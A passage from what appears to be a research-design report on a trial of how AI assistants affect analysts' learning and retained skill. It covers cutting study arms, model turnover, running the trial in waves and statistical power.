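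The least harmful cut would be to drop the hint group, which would reduce the number of participants by a third. Dropping the delayed test would save only about two hours per person, and the companies would be unable to tell a lasting gain from a fading one.

A newer model may replace the one in the trial before the results are ready. The scores with AI will go out of date first. The estimate of retained gain may stay valid longer, because a more accurate model won't necessarily change how people learn. In Liu and colleagues' two fraction experiments, GPT-5 had the solution to every practice problem in advance, so a better model could hardly have given more accurate answers. But a new assistant might explain things differently or do more of the work unasked, and either could affect learning.

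The companies could update parts of the trial separately. Running a new model on the same tests without an analyst might take a day. Giving the assisted test to a few dozen new analysts would show roughly how much the model helps people who haven't practised with it. Only measuring the retained gain requires another six weeks of practice and a four-week wait.

Researchers could also run the whole trial in six waves of 157 analysts, using the latest model in each wave and always including a group with ordinary materials. Comparing groups within each wave would keep differences between the waves' recruits from being mistaken for an effect of the model. Combining the six waves would give an estimate of the average effect of several models. A single wave, with about 42 people finishing in each group, could detect a retained gain or loss only if it were about half a standard deviation or larger,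 even after adjusting for the pretest.
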